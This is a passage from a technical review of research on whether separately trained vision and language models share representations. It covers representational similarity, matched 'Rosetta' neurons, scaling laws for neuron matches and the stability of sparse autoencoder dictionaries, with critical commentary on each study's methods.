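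The copies differ mostly in how they represent individual images rather than categories. Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category's 100 images and compared the ten averages. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was 88 percent for the averages and 44 percent for individual images. Averaging alone doesn't explain the difference, because averages of randomly grouped images were less consistent than the category averages. So if the average activation for dogs is close to the average for cats and far from the average for trucks in one copy, the same is probably true in another, but the copies differ in which dog images they represent most similarly.

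This is some of the best evidence for the loosest reading, though ten averages give only 45 pairwise distances. CIFAR-10 has six animal categories and four vehicle categories, so 24 of those distances are between an animal and a vehicle. Two networks could therefore score quite high by separating animals from vehicles, even if they agreed on little else. A test with many breeds of dog or types of truck would be more demanding.

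The low figure for individual images also needs careful interpretation. The last layer of All-CNN-C has ten activation maps, one for each category. If each map scores one category, as is usual in this design, then every copy has a dog unit in that layer, and the dog units correspond. The copies' distance tables can still disagree because of the other nine maps. Suppose both copies give two dog photos equal dog scores. The first copy gives one photo a high cat score and the other a high horse score, while the second gives both photos the same score in every category. The photos are then far apart in the first copy and identical in the second. So the supposedly loosest reading of consistency can fail in a layer where the strictest one holds.

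Part of the apparent difference between copies comes from the distance measure. The 44 percent is for correlation distance, the usual choice in neuroscience. With Euclidean distance, the same layers had a consistency of 74 percent for individual images and 95 percent for category averages. Subtracting each unit's average activation before computing correlation distance also raised consistency slightly.

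Dropout reduced the differences between copies but didn't remove them. With 60 percent of units switched off at random during training, consistency in the last layer rose from 44 to about 65 percent. Mehrer and colleagues think this is partly because dropout makes the images of a category cluster more tightly around their average. With 80 percent of units switched off, the averages themselves became less consistent.

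Training increased the differences in how the networks arranged images. Consistency in the last layer was high after the first pass through the training images and fell as accuracy rose. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the training goal requires a network to separate categories but hardly constrains where each image goes within its category.

### The same labels with different activations

In *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) make a similar point by constructing two networks that give every image the same label but have different representations. They count two representations as the same if one is a linear transformation of the other, as with the rotated activations in the example above.

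They start with a trained network whose penultimate layer has activations $x$ for an image. The final layer turns these into one score per category, $s = Wx + b$, and the highest score determines the label. They then apply a nonlinear function $f$ that always increases, such as the cube, to every score. If a photograph's scores for dog, cat and bus are 3, 2 and 1, the new scores are 27, 8 and 1, so the label is still "dog". But no linear formula turns 3, 2 and 1 into 27, 8 and 1. Finally, they calculate penultimate activations $y$ that would produce the new scores and train a second network to output $y$ for each image.

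Contrary to what Dong and colleagues claim, $x$ and $y$ can be linearly related even when the scores are related in this way. The penultimate layer has more units than there are categories, so the scores don't determine its activations. For instance, the layer could contain both a quantity and its cube. One network's final layer could use the quantity and another's could use the cube, with exactly the same penultimate activations in both networks. The argument still shows how to construct particular pairs of networks with the same labels and different representations.

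Dong and colleagues also measured how well a linear transformation predicts one network's activations from another's. On CIFAR-10, it explained 51.2 percent of the variance for their constructed pair and 63.4 to 87.5 percent for pairs trained normally from different random starts, depending on the architecture. For normally trained pairs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it explained 53.6 to 65.9 percent. Normal training thus produces more similar networks than the task requires, at least on CIFAR-10, where the two kinds of pair can be compared. Explained variance was generally higher for deeper networks.

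Dong and colleagues also found less agreement when they compared only the most selective units of each network. *Complete or Sparse* reports the opposite tendency for individual units. But Dong and colleagues' smaller selections left fewer units to predict from, which would lower explained variance even if selective units recurred as reliably as others. A random selection of the same size would have been a useful control.

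For the loosest reading, the construction means that equal accuracy, or even identical labels, can't replace a comparison of the activations. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces networks that differ this much, so the measurements on retrained copies matter more.

### Whether similarity carries over to new photographs

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether two models that are similar on one image data set are also similar on others. They tested 64 vision models on 23 data sets, including everyday objects, flowers, textures and medical images. For each pair of models they computed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which, like RSA, compares two tables of similarities between images.

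They then checked whether the pairs of models that were most similar on one data set were also the most similar on another. For example, three pairs might have CKA values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on photographs of pets and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on medical images. The correlation between the two lists would be 1, although every pair is much less similar on the medical images. A high correlation therefore means that the relative similarities carry over, even if the models are not alike.

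The average correlation over all pairs of data sets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The training objective, meaning the task a model is trained to do, mattered most. Relative similarities carried over between data sets best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of the same photo, and worst between models trained on labelled categories and models trained on images with text. Differences in size had a smaller effect, and whether a model was a convolutional network or a transformer made little difference.

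Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained on categories or text learn features tied to those categories, which transfer poorly to images of other things. They also mention that the cause could be their choice of layer, since they took the self-supervised models' activations from a layer further removed from the task. The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from that of the training data, because only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, learned from labels.

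Image-text models were the most similar to one another, regardless of architecture. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were highly accurate but had low similarity. On data sets limited to one domain, such as flowers, accurate models tended to be similar, possibly because telling similar flowers apart requires particular details, while varied photographs offer more ways to recognize an object, including its surroundings. Two models may therefore represent flowers very similarly but dogs and buses much less so, and a claim that networks respond alike has to specify the images as well as the networks.

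## Single neurons that recur across vision models

Two models can have a high CKA even if no unit in one closely matches a unit in the other. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for individual units that recur across models that differ from each other far more than Li and colleagues' four copies of AlexNet. They named these units after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts.

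### Matching image generators with recognition models

Five of the eight models take images as input. One ResNet50 learned from ImageNet's labels. A second ResNet50 and a vision transformer used the DINO method to learn from the same photographs without labels. MAE, another transformer, learned to fill in hidden patches of photographs, and CLIP-ResNet50 learned from web images and their accompanying text. The other three models, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. The GANs' layers also have activation maps.

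A GAN can't take photographs as input, so Dravid and colleagues had it generate 1,600 pictures, recorded its activation maps, and then ran the pictures through a recognition model. Where two maps differed in size, they enlarged the smaller one. They then correlated every unit in the GAN with every unit in the recognition model, across all pictures and positions and regardless of layer. They counted a pair as a match only if each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours, the five units in the opposite model that correlated most with it.

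To find units common to more than two models, they compared each model's units with the GAN's. If a GAN unit matched a unit in ResNet50 and also a unit in CLIP, all three were grouped together. This doesn't guarantee that the ResNet50 and CLIP units resemble each other. In the worst case, two units that each have a correlation of 0.7 with the GAN's unit could be almost uncorrelated with each other. Comparing the recognition models directly would have ruled this out.

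### About 50 concepts, mostly parts and colours

Several units in one GAN often had similar activation maps, for example for edges or faces. Dravid and colleagues merged such units into a single concept if they were among each other's five nearest neighbours within the GAN. This typically left around 50 concepts, each made up of one or more units. The paper shows the full set of concepts for several ImageNet classes, including tench (a freshwater fish), briard (a dog breed), goldfish, church and espresso.

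The shared units respond to some whole objects, but also to many parts, colours and other simple properties. For tench, they respond to the fish and to the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it. For animals, examples include noses and ears. Other units respond to contours, shading and skin tone.

Even the fish unit is weaker evidence for a shared category than it seems. The researchers compiled these sets one class at a time, presumably from generated pictures of that class alone. If every picture contains a tench, the correlation depends on where the fish is in the picture, not on whether the unit distinguishes tench from goldfish or trout, so a unit that responds to anything shiny and scaly would match just as well.

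To see what a shared unit responds to, Dravid and colleagues searched for GAN inputs that made the GAN's unit reproduce a given activation map, and repeated the search from different starting points. The resulting images showed that one unit, which had seemed to respond to a hat, responded to the colour red. Its counterparts in the two transformers are in the first two layers, whereas the counterparts of three other concepts are in layers 6 to 11, counting from 0. This fits the usual pattern of colours in early layers and object parts in later ones.

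Some matched units make the same mistake. In one picture of a briard whose tongue isn't visible, a unit in StyleGAN-XL and its counterpart in the DINO-trained ResNet50 were both active where the tongue would normally be. Both units may respond to the area below a dog's nose. A match between networks doesn't rule out such mistakes, because both networks can learn the same coincidence from similar photographs. Every model in that comparison except CLIP had trained on ImageNet.

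Dravid and colleagues also edited pictures through the shared units. They set the activation map of one or two units to its lowest value, then searched for an input that would make the GAN produce the edited maps. This emptied a glass of beer and removed food from a plate. The appendix of *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) also shows edits that add a tongue to a dog and foam to an espresso. These edits are good evidence that the units track beer, food and tongues, but weaker evidence that the units produce them, because the researchers changed the GAN's input rather than the units directly. Changing units directly had caused visible flaws in large GANs.

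Another experiment started from photographs of dogs and used matched units to guide a GAN trained only to generate cats. The resulting cats had the dogs' poses. The units for noses, ears and contours therefore work for both animals, so they are useful for recognizing a dog but not specific to dogs.

### Counting matches as models grow

Dravid, Gandelsman and Efros later worked with Yasaman Bahri to study how the number of shared units changes with model size. Their June 2026 paper, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, uses a stricter matching rule. Two units match only if each is the other's single nearest neighbour, so a unit has at most one match.

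All the models in this study are transformers, and the units are the neurons in their MLP layers, which process each patch of the image separately. The three families of recognition models are OpenCLIP, which learned from images with text, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Pixio, which learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, possibly because they refine a picture over many steps, and each step depends more on the previous picture than on any one unit. The new study uses one-step versions. For each comparison, the generator made 50,000 images, 50 for each ImageNet class.

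The researchers paired generators and recognition models of roughly equal size, from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and counted the matches. The number of matches $|\mathcal{R}|$ grew as a power of the number of neurons $x$,

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

with an exponent $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, ten times as many neurons give $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as many matches. The share of neurons with a match is then 4/10, or about 40 percent, of what it was. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. Over that range, an exponent of 0.6 means about five times as many matches and a share about a third as large.

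These curves fit the data closely, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but they have few points: five model sizes each for OpenCLIP and Pixio, and only three for DINOv2. Almost any smoothly rising series of three numbers would fit a power law well. Size also isn't the only thing that changes along a curve, because the three smallest generators come from one family and the two largest each come from a different family. The general trend seems fairly reliable because it appears in all three recognition families, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact exponent or extrapolate the curves to much larger models.

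Some units in a generator also had a match in two recognition models at once, such as Pixio and OpenCLIP. The number of these units grew in a similar way.

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception because its number of matches doesn't rise steadily with model size. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps some statistics of the intermediate layers close to their earlier values, and the researchers suspect this changes how the model arranges features among its neurons. If they are right, the number of matches depends on details of training that needn't affect how well a model recognizes objects.

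### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

Controls matter here because the matching rule alone isn't very strict. Suppose two models have $n$ units each, and the table of correlations contains only independent random numbers. An entry is a match if it is the largest in both its row and its column, so it has to be the largest of $2n-1$ numbers. With $n^2$ entries, the expected number of matches is

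$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

Half of all units would then have a match, and the number of matches would grow with model size. Real correlation tables aren't like this, partly because many units can share the same nearest neighbour, but one still has to measure how many matches appear by chance.

Two controls tested whether units in different models match by chance. Untrained networks had only a marginal number of matches, with no systematic growth with size. The second control used trained networks but shuffled the activations of one model, so that the correlations compared a patch of one image with an unrelated patch of another. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each unit is active, but the number of matches fell to between roughly 20 and 100, again with no systematic growth. So most matches depend on both models responding to the same content, and larger models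 don't get more matches just by having more candidates.

However, the shuffling mixes positions as well as images, so two units that respond to the centre of any picture would match in the real comparison but not in the shuffled one. Shuffling whole images while keeping each patch in its place would show how many matches come from position.

Three further checks support the method. Counting pairs of neurons that were among each other's top few neighbours, instead of only each other's nearest, gave more matches but similar exponents. The set of matches had largely stabilized by 50,000 images. The researchers also matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2, which both accept photographs, once on real images and once on generated ones. The generated images gave about 93 percent as many matches, and the two sets of matches overlapped by roughly 0.8 (shared matches divided by all matches in either set). By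 my arithmetic, about 86 of every 100 matches found on real photographs also appeared on generated ones.

### Matched units become more selective

The researchers next asked whether each matched unit responds to one visual feature or several. They gave GPT-5.4, a language model that can interpret images, the 20 images that most activated a unit, with maps of where the unit was active. They then asked the model whether a single visual feature explained all 20. For each OpenCLIP model, they tested five groups of 100 matched units and five groups of 100 unmatched ones.

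As model size increased, the share of units with a single feature rose among matched units and fell among unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* calls this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

To check GPT-5.4's judgment, the researchers asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a unit. Five came from just below the top 20 in the ranking, and five came from the bottom half. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, telling strongly activating images from images in the bottom half is fairly easy, and the researchers ran this test only on a small OpenCLIP model. Showing GPT-5.4 more images lowered the share of units that it judged to have a single feature, but the gap between matched and unmatched units stayed about the same, which makes the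 gap more trustworthy than the percentages.

Gale and colleagues' objection to relying on top images also applies here, since 20 images are only 0.04 percent of the 50,000. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to count stripes, curved edges and glossy surfaces as single features. A rise in selectivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more units are selective for dogs or buses.

### Why the number might grow more slowly than the model

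The researchers explain both trends with a mathematical model of limited capacity. It assumes superposition, with more features than the network's $N$ neurons. Ranked from most to least useful, feature $r$ has importance

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

A larger $\beta$ means that importance falls faster down the ranking.

Each feature also has an isolation score $s_r$, computed from the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. It is the variance in that neuron due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. A score of 3 means the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance, and a score of 0 means no neuron isolates the feature.

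Isolation is useful but limited. The network is assumed to choose the scores that maximize

$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning a clean one. The limit grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because each neuron adds a similar amount of variance to share out.

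A little more isolation for feature $r$ is worth $w_r/(1+s_r)$. If this were larger for one feature than for another, the network could gain by shifting isolation between them. In the best allocation, it is therefore the same for every feature that has any isolation. Writing $r_0$ for the rank at which isolation reaches zero, this gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

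and zero for less important features. Adding up these scores gives a total that grows as $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the total has to equal $\kappa N$, the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

For example, take $\beta = 2$ and a network whose cutoff is at rank 100. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff is at about 200:

| Rank of feature | Isolation in the small network | Isolation with four times the neurons |
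|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

To connect isolation with matching, the researchers assume that two networks share the same ranking of features but mix the less important ones differently. If a feature has isolation $s$ in both networks, the correlation between its two neurons is then $s/(1+s)$. A score of 3 gives 0.75, and a score of 1 gives 0.5, the threshold that Li and colleagues used for AlexNet. If a match requires a score of at least 3, the small network in the table has 50 matched features and the larger one has 100. Because the larger network has four times as many neurons, the share of neurons with a match falls by half. The features that already had a match also become much less mixed with others, as the measurements of selectivity suggest.

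In this model, the exponent for the number of matches is $1/\beta$, so the measured range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The researchers didn't measure $\beta$ independently, and any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ above 1, so the slow growth is a weak test of the model. The polarization effect is a better test because it doesn't depend on choosing $\beta$ to fit the data.

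They also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents, but they built the simulated activations from the isolation scores that the model predicts. The simulation therefore shows that their matching rule can detect such an arrangement, but does not show whether training produces it.

Another simplification that matters for object categories is that the model gives each well-isolated feature only one neuron of its own. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly. Zhou and colleagues' scene network had 15 units for buildings, and Dravid and colleagues had to merge similar units in their GANs.

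### The same trends in language models

The study also analyzes language models, but separately, without matching vision units to language units. The models come from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and have about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. On roughly 10 million pieces of text, the exponents again fell between about 0.5 and 0.7. An earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starts. Its hypothesis was that neurons common to several models are more likely to respond to a single thing.

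The researchers measured selectivity differently in this part of the study, by whether a neuron's output weights point towards a small set of words. Matched neurons were more selective in larger models, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed near zero. The two measures have little in common, so the agreement with the vision results is more interesting, but the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

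Only the language models provide evidence that matched units become more specialized as models get larger: the texts that most activated them more often contained code or mathematics. One matched neuron in a Pythia model almost perfectly picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This is one hand-picked pair, but the matched neuron comes closer than anything in the vision results to a shared unit that detects a whole category. A comparable test in vision would check whether larger models share units for particular dog breeds while smaller ones share only units for fur or snouts.

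### What a match means for a category

A unit's nearest neighbour can still respond quite differently, because the rule sets no minimum correlation. Suppose a unit in one model is active on every image of one dog breed and on nothing else. The closest unit in the other model is equally active on that breed and three others. With 1,000 equally common classes, their correlation is about $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. If neither unit has a closer partner, they count as a match, just like two units with a correlation of 0.95. Both models would represent these dogs as having something in common, but with different category boundaries.

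One-to-one matching can also undercount categories that have many units. Of the 25 bus units in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, at most seven could pair with the seven in VGG-16, even if both networks represented buses equally well. If a network represents a category as a direction across many units, and no single unit follows that direction closely, the category may have no match.

This suggests that the share of matched units might also fall because larger models have more duplicate units for each feature, leaving more of them without a match. But if duplicates explained most of the fall, counting several neighbours per unit should bring the exponent closer to 1. The exponent stayed well below 1 for every number of neighbours the researchers tried. This is some evidence against duplicates as the main cause, though models could also differ in how they divide a category, which counting extra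 neighbours wouldn't fully correct.

The number of shared units can also grow while most units have no match. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons had 8,000 matches (a made-up number). With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 600,000 neurons would have about 41,000 matches, but the number of unmatched neurons would rise from 32,000 to about 559,000. This result could be described as either increasing agreement or increasing divergence.

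As with AlexNet, a unit may have no match even when the other network carries the same information. The researchers warn against treating the matched units as a complete account of what models share.

It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from differences between the models' designs, because the 2026 vision comparisons include no retrained copies of the same model. Matching neurons between two DINOv2 models trained from different random starts would show how much mismatch the random start alone can cause.

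## Learned directions shared across vision models

If a network spreads a category over many units, no single unit in another network can match it, but a direction in that network's activation space might. Longon and colleagues found that directions learned by a sparse autoencoder sometimes match better between retrained networks than units do. Whether such directions represent "dog" or "bus" consistently depends on what kind of direction an autoencoder tends to learn and whether a second autoencoder learns the same ones.

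### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a long list $z$ of amounts, none of them negative. The decoder reconstructs $x$ by multiplying these amounts by a dictionary $D$, whose rows are directions of length 1, and adding up the results. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\sum_x \Big( \lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z) \Big), \qquad z = \max(0,\; xW + b),$$

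where $W$ and $b$ are the encoder's weights and constants. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $R(z)$, penalizes using many directions at once and can simply be the sum of the amounts, while $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps the $K$ largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the layer has units, so features that share units can each get a direction.

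In the earlier made-up layer, units A, B and C each respond to one breed of dog, and all three respond to cars. A car has activations (1, 1, 1). A dictionary with only the three breed directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), represents a car with an amount of 1 of each, for a total of 3. A car direction, $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$, can represent it alone with an amount of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. The penalty is therefore lower with a separate direction for cars, and the encoder can keep that direction inactive on dogs even though every unit responds to both dogs and cars.

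However, the objective does not include categories. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries contain the directions that a classifier uses for its own categories. They compared the output layer's weights for each category with the most similar direction in the dictionary, where a score of 1 would mean a perfect match. For TopK autoencoders, the average score was about 0.17 in ConvNeXt, whether the dictionary had 512 directions or 32,000. The average never exceeded 0.33 in a ResNet50 or 0.29 in a vision transformer.

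Part of this gap may arise because the output layer's weights have to separate a category from all the others, whereas a dictionary direction only has to describe the activations. In the three-unit example, the direction for terriers is (1, 0, 0), but the score that picks them out is A − B − C, with weights (1, −1, −1). Even a perfect dictionary would therefore have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with the output weights for terriers.

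Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with exactly one direction per object. For TopK autoencoders, the best direction for an object correctly indicated whether the object was in the collage 81 to 83 percent of the time. That isn't very impressive because, if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the size of the set.

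### Retraining the dictionary on the same network

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its directions can change when a researcher retrains it on the same activations. Fel and colleagues ran several methods four times each, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions of two runs one-to-one and averaged the cosine similarities. For DINOv2, with 2,000 directions per dictionary, they report:

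| Method | Average similarity between runs | Variance of the activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% |
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of the non-negative factorization that Mikriukov and colleagues used to mine concepts. They are much more consistent than ordinary autoencoders but reproduce the activations less accurately.

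As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a similarity of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. The same average could also arise if nearly every direction had a moderately similar counterpart. The differences between runs can't come from the network, because all the runs used the same trained DINOv2. Autoencoders trained on language models also vary between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 percent of the directions recurred with a different seed.

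Fel and colleagues propose the archetypal autoencoder in the table as a solution. They group the activations into clusters and build every direction as a weighted average of the cluster centres, which keeps the directions close to real data. The relaxed version also allows a small correction to each average.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that every archetypal run starts from the same cluster centres. The dictionaries are identical before training, so their similarity afterwards doesn't show that they converged. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits, measuring average cosine distance, where 0 means identical dictionaries. Ordinary TopK autoencoders with random starts ended 0.433 apart, and archetypal ones ended 0.243 apart. Ordinary autoencoders that also started from the cluster centres ended only 0.068 apart, so adding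 the archetypal constraint to the shared start made the runs agree less. In a test on a language model, archetypal autoencoders with random starts converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

The vision test covers only one category and one choice of settings. But the objection seems right, because a fixed start makes a result reproducible without showing that the network favours those directions over others. The objection doesn't affect Fel and colleagues' other two tests, on which archetypal dictionaries also did better. With 32,000 directions, the best version scored 0.50 to 0.62 on the comparison with output weights, and accuracy on the collages was about 95 percent. Anchoring directions to real activations may therefore help find object categories even if it doesn't make dictionaries converge.

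### Why two good dictionaries can disagree

Dictionaries of different sizes can disagree because of feature splitting, in which one direction in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one (*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the standard example, from a language model, in which a direction for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into directions for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. The paper argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting such hierarchies, so the splits partly reflect the method's assumptions.

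A similar example shows why. Suppose a network represents a left-facing dog as $d + l$, where $d$ is its only direction for dogs and $l$ is its direction for anything that faces left. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary that contains both needs 1 unit of each to represent the dog, for a total of 2. A dictionary with the combined direction $(d + l)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ units, so its penalty is lower. With 100 animals that can face left or right, 102 separate directions are enough, but 200 combined directions have a lower penalty. A dictionary with room for 200 would therefore contain two directions for dogs, even though the network has only one.

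The 15 dog units in AlexNet can't be an artifact of this kind, because Zhou and colleagues counted the network's own units. The result from Fel and colleagues' archetypal dictionary is harder to interpret. Their dictionary separates rabbits' ears, faces and paws more clearly than a TopK dictionary does. The network may represent a rabbit mainly as a set of parts, or the dictionary may have divided a more unified representation.

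Dictionaries of the same size can also disagree. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out that a continuously varying concept may lie on a curved surface rather than along one direction. Suppose the activations for a car trace a circle as the car turns. One dictionary might cover the circle with directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another with directions at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Both can reconstruct every view exactly, but each direction's best match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of only $\cos 45° \approx 0.71$.

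Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide evidence for something similar in language models. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a direction as recurring if its cosine similarity to some direction in another run was at least 0.7. Many directions were stable, recurring in nearly every run, and a smaller group were unstable, recurring in almost none. Removing the stable directions damaged the reconstruction much more than removing even four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable directions spanned roughly the same subspace in every run.

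Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about retrained networks, which seemed to share subspaces but not the individual units that span them. Here the ambiguity arises within a single network, from how the autoencoder represents it. Comparing dictionaries from two networks is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for how well two dictionaries from the same network agree.

### One dictionary for three models

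In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on several models at once, so they did not have to match separate dictionaries afterwards. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images paired with text) and a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its last-layer activations $A^{(i)}$ into amounts $Z$, and uses the same amounts to reconstruct the activations of every model for the same photographs:

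$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \rVert, \qquad Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big).$$

Concept 12 therefore has a different direction in each model, but its amount has to be useful for reconstructing all three.

Thasarathan and colleagues use two scores for a concept's universality. Firing entropy measures how evenly the concept is active across models. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of all the times the concept is active, the score is

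$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i.$$

The score is 1 if the concept is active equally often in all three models, $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$ if active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts had scores near 1, and a second group had scores around 0.6.

A concept could be active equally often in two models but respond to dogs in one and equally common cats in the other. The second score, co-fire proportion, therefore measures the share of a concept's activity in one model that occurs on image patches where the concept is active in all three. The score was above 0.5 for roughly the 100 concepts that contribute most to the reconstruction, and declined gradually for the rest. It was lower for DINOv2 (0.27) than for ViT (0.33) or SigLIP (0.34).

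The shared concepts that Thasarathan and colleagues illustrate include colours, curves, thin wiry objects, dog faces without the eyes, open animal jaws, snouts, and the faces of animals in a group. A few, such as keypads and auditoriums, are close to whole objects or scenes, but none is simply "dog" or "bus". These are selected examples, so they don't rule out such concepts, but the pattern is similar to that of the Rosetta Neurons, which responded to many parts and colours. A shared concept can also apply to more than one category. The concept for lower jaws, learned from ImageNet, was active on both anim ​jaws and human jaws in celebrity portraits.

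The models don't always respond to a shared concept in the same way. When Thasarathan and colleagues synthesized images to activate the concept for brown grass, the images from some models included birds. Other concepts were active in only one model. DINOv2 had concepts for converging lines and tilted views, and SigLIP had one that responded both to star shapes and to the word "star".

### How much of the agreement comes from joint training

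As a check, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model and paired its directions one-to-one with those of the joint dictionary. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the concepts, 38 percent had a match for ViT, 26 percent for DINOv2 and 23 percent for SigLIP. No concept had a match in a dictionary of random directions, so these matches aren't due to chance.

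Thasarathan and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that joint training discovers concepts that separate training may miss. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on DINOv2 also disagree about many directions. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from joint training without the overlap between two such dictionaries, measured in the same way. The overlap also depends on the threshold for counting a match. Fel and colleagues describe an important rabbit concept as having no counterpart in another run, where its best match is 0.58. Thasarathan and colleagues would count that pair as a match.

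Among the 1,000 concepts that were most often active together in all three models, the average similarity to the separately trained directions was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues report this as an overall increase in consistency. The increase makes it more plausible that the most widely shared concepts reflect something in each model, though the evidence for SigLIP is weak.

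Joint training could also create agreement between models. Suppose DINOv2 has a direction for dogs, while ViT has only separate directions for terriers and poodles. DINOv2's dog concept helps to reconstruct ViT's activations if ViT's decoder assigns it the average of the terrier and poodle directions. ViT's encoder can then learn to activate the concept whenever either breed appears. The autoencoder then has one shared dog concept, though only DINOv2 had a single direction for dogs. This result isn't wrong, since both models carry the information, but it shows that the category can be read from both models, not that both represent it in the same way.

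Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their objective favours concepts that all the models represent well, because these reduce the total error most. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias towards shared features in crosscoders, which are similar jointly trained autoencoders used mostly on language models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite error, in which the sparsity penalty made many features falsely appear to exist in only one of two models. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a joint dictionary for language models, claims only that such a dictionary can be learned. A useful control for the vision result would be to include an untrained network and count the concepts it appears to share.

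### Dimensions of similarity in 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 pretrained models without training a joint dictionary. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 object categories. For each model they recorded, as in representational similarity analysis, how alike the second-to-last layer's responses were for every pair of photographs. They scaled these similarities to lie between 0 and 1 and approximated the resulting table $S$ by

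$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W \ge 0,$$

where $W$ has one row per photograph and 50 columns, called dimensions. Each entry, or loading, says how strongly a photograph belongs to a dimension. If two dog photographs have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a dimension for animals, that dimension contributes $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ to their similarity.

A dimension is therefore a list of loadings on photographs, not a direction in the layer. This allows direct comparison of dimensions between models, since all the models use the same photographs. It also means that the study tests for a shared representation only in the loosest sense, though in more detail than a single correlation between two tables.

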